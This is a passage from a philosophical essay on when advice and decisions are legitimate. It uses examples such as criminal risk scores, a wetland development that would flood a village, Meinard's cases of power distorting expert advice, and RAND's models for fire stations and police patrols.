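To meet the truthfulness condition, a court would have to look for criticism of the score before using it, including from defendants who were labeled high-risk but never reoffended. To meet the effectiveness condition, it would have to convince judges, defendants and the public that the scores are relevant, and change the program or the decision if it couldn't. A judge who trusts the score because it comes from a computer has been convinced without hearing any objections. A long technical report may list every known flaw, but it can't convince judges and defendants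 if none of them can follow it.

This is a better diagnosis than "unfair" because the court can see from it what to do next. It is less satisfying for the defendant, because even after an open debate the court may still choose the definition under which a third of the harmless people in his group get a high-risk label. If he is jailed as a result, he can hardly be expected to find that choice convincing.

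### When the client's judgment harms someone else

The judge is the client in this case, but the defendant is the one who goes to jail. Even if the judge accepts the score after weighing the arguments carefully, his acceptance does not justify the score to the defendant. Advice that fits a client's deliberated judgment is justified to that client, but other people may still have valid objections to it.

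Suppose a developer wants to build warehouses on a wetland above a village. Filling in all of it would earn him €5 million, and filling in half would earn him €3 million. The wetland soaks up heavy rain, and without it the villagers can expect €1 million of flood damage. His analyst puts the villagers' case to him as strongly as she can. He finds no mistake in it, but he won't have to pay for the damage, and his deliberated judgment is still to fill in the whole wetland.

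An analyst who told the applicant to care more about nature for the good of his soul would be paternalistic. The villagers aren't being paternalistic, because their complaint isn't about his good. If the council refuses him permission in order to protect the villagers, it isn't treating him as unable to run his own life. Mill likewise argued for leaving people alone only in conduct that concerns themselves.

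However, non-paternalism in decision aiding bans every outside standard. Taken literally, it would forbid the analyst to let the villagers' claim affect her advice, even though that claim has authority whether or not the developer accepts it. She can avoid this difficulty by separating the question of what the developer would choose by his own standards from the question of what he may do to the village. She should answer the first honestly, without pretending that on reflection he prefers the smaller project. On the second, the villagers' claim limits his options much as a law would, and she can refuse to plan a project that she couldn't defend to the villagers.

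Adding up the money doesn't answer the second question. The full project earns the developer €2 million more than the half project and costs the villagers €1 million, so its total is higher. But a villager with a flooded kitchen receives none of the €2 million. Suppose the analyst asks the villagers for their objections and learns that a basin costing €0.8 million would hold back the water. With the basin, the developer earns €4.2 million and the village stays dry. He would still rather save the €0.8 million, but he can live with this plan and defend it in public. The villagers may have further objections, for example about who will maintain the basin in twenty years.

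### How the exchange can go wrong

Meinard (2023), in *Power and distortions of decision support*, uses environmental impact assessment as his first example of how power can spoil the exchange between client and analyst. In practice, the developer pays for the study of his own project, and an expert who reports too many problems may not get the next contract. Meinard calls this power crushing knowledge. In his second example, a water agency finances wetland management plans and supplies the tools, so the experts who write the plans tend to see what the agency's tools can measure.

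Meinard's third example comes from Guinea, where colonial administrators and ecologists believed that patches of forest around villages were the remains of a larger forest that the villagers had destroyed. The anthropologists James Fairhead and Melissa Leach argued in 1996 that villagers had created many of these patches themselves. The administrators and ecologists had convinced each other and had no reason to ask the villagers, who knew better. The fourth example is Meinard's own broken bone. He paid the doctor, but the doctor had the knowledge and therefore the power.

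Searching for counter-arguments would have helped in Guinea, because villagers could have supplied the missing objection. It helps less when the expert depends on the developer for money, because the expert can interview every villager and still write weak versions of what they said. Letting the council choose the expert while the developer pays would help more than asking the expert to try harder.

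Even an honest and thorough search can leave everyone convinced of something false. If the engineers, the council and the villagers all examine the basin and nobody suspects a fault in the rock beneath it, their decision is legitimate on Meinard and Tsoukiàs's account, even if the village later floods. This seems acceptable, since nobody could have done better at the time. It is harder to accept when the people convinced are also those who suffer. A minority that has never had access to schools may sincerely agree that it doesn't need them. The theory then gives an analyst no ground for calling a decision based on that agreement illegitimate, whereas a substantive theory does.

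Analysts also rarely talk to everyone affected by a decision. They usually talk to representatives, such as union officials, councillors or a few "typical" residents. New York's elected mayor enthusiastically supported RAND, but Green and Kolesar write that the institute had no constituency outside his office. The neighbourhoods that lost their fire stations went to court. Meinard and Tsoukiàs ask whether convincing representatives is enough, and what follows if the people they represent disagree, but leave both questions open. The answer probably depends on how directly the decision affects someone. A councillor can more easily speak for taxpayers about the cost of a fire engine than for a family it will no longer reach in time.

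Another difficulty is that each piece of advice builds on earlier advice. In the Italian case, the company's information department asked a research agency for help, and the agency's mapping experts consulted another of its units, which consulted a university. The mapping experts were therefore both analysts and clients, and the manager who signed the contract was three steps away from the person who best understood the method. Software takes assumptions even further from the people who made them. More than 40 police departments received a RAND program for allocating patrol cars, but the program didn't explicitly represent calls that need several cars. In New York these made up over 30% of calls, and after the city cut its patrols in the late 1970s, the program seriously underestimated delays.

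Nobody can justify everything they rely on. Meinard and Tsoukiàs joke that trying would mean defending Pythagoras and Aristotle, but they don't say where an analyst should stop. She could begin with the inherited assumptions that would change her recommendation if they were false. For example, a police chief who uses a program to dispatch cars should know that it sends one car to a riot, but he doesn't need to examine the theory of queues.

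### Consent and good results without persuasion

Some decisions seem legitimate although nobody has convinced the people affected. If two companies agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, the loser has to accept it even if he thinks it is wrong. When the pianist tells his doctor "you decide", her choice becomes legitimate in a similar way. Meinard and Tsoukiàs could reply that the companies were convinced earlier, when they agreed to arbitration. This seems right, and it means people can be convinced to accept a procedure instead of a particular result. But consent counts only for those who give it, so the developer can't consent for the village. Few residents of the Bronx agreed to the use of a model to choose their fire stations.

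Good results can legitimize more decisions than consent can, because people can benefit without having agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally justified if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by deciding for themselves. Cyr (2019), in *AI, Government and Legitimate Authority*, applies this to algorithms that support decisions. Instructions can then save people the effort of full deliberation and help them coordinate. A driver who follows a traffic light benefits in both ways without hearing an argument for it. However, Cyr raises lack of transparency as a problem for algorithms in this role. Unlike a driver, who can see how traffic lights work, a defendant can't see whether a risk score reflects the reasons that apply to his case.

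The philosopher Fabienne Peter has made a more general objection to theories on which the facts alone make a decision legitimate. According to *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, her objection is that a decision might be legitimate on such a theory even though nobody is in a position to know that it is. If RAND's closures really were the best way to save lives, they could be legitimate on a substantive theory even while the city, the courts and the residents didn't know whether they were the best way.

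It is also doubtful that results can be good regardless of what people think. *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, a reply to Peter, points out that some philosophers take facts about reasons to depend on people's attitudes. If they are right, a theory based on facts may turn into one based on people's wills. This hardly matters in a fire, since nearly everyone wants to get out alive, and a firefighter can break down a door first and explain later. It matters more when a city must choose between a short average trip and equal trips for every district. Which is better depends partly on how residents weigh the two, and the city can't find this out without asking them.
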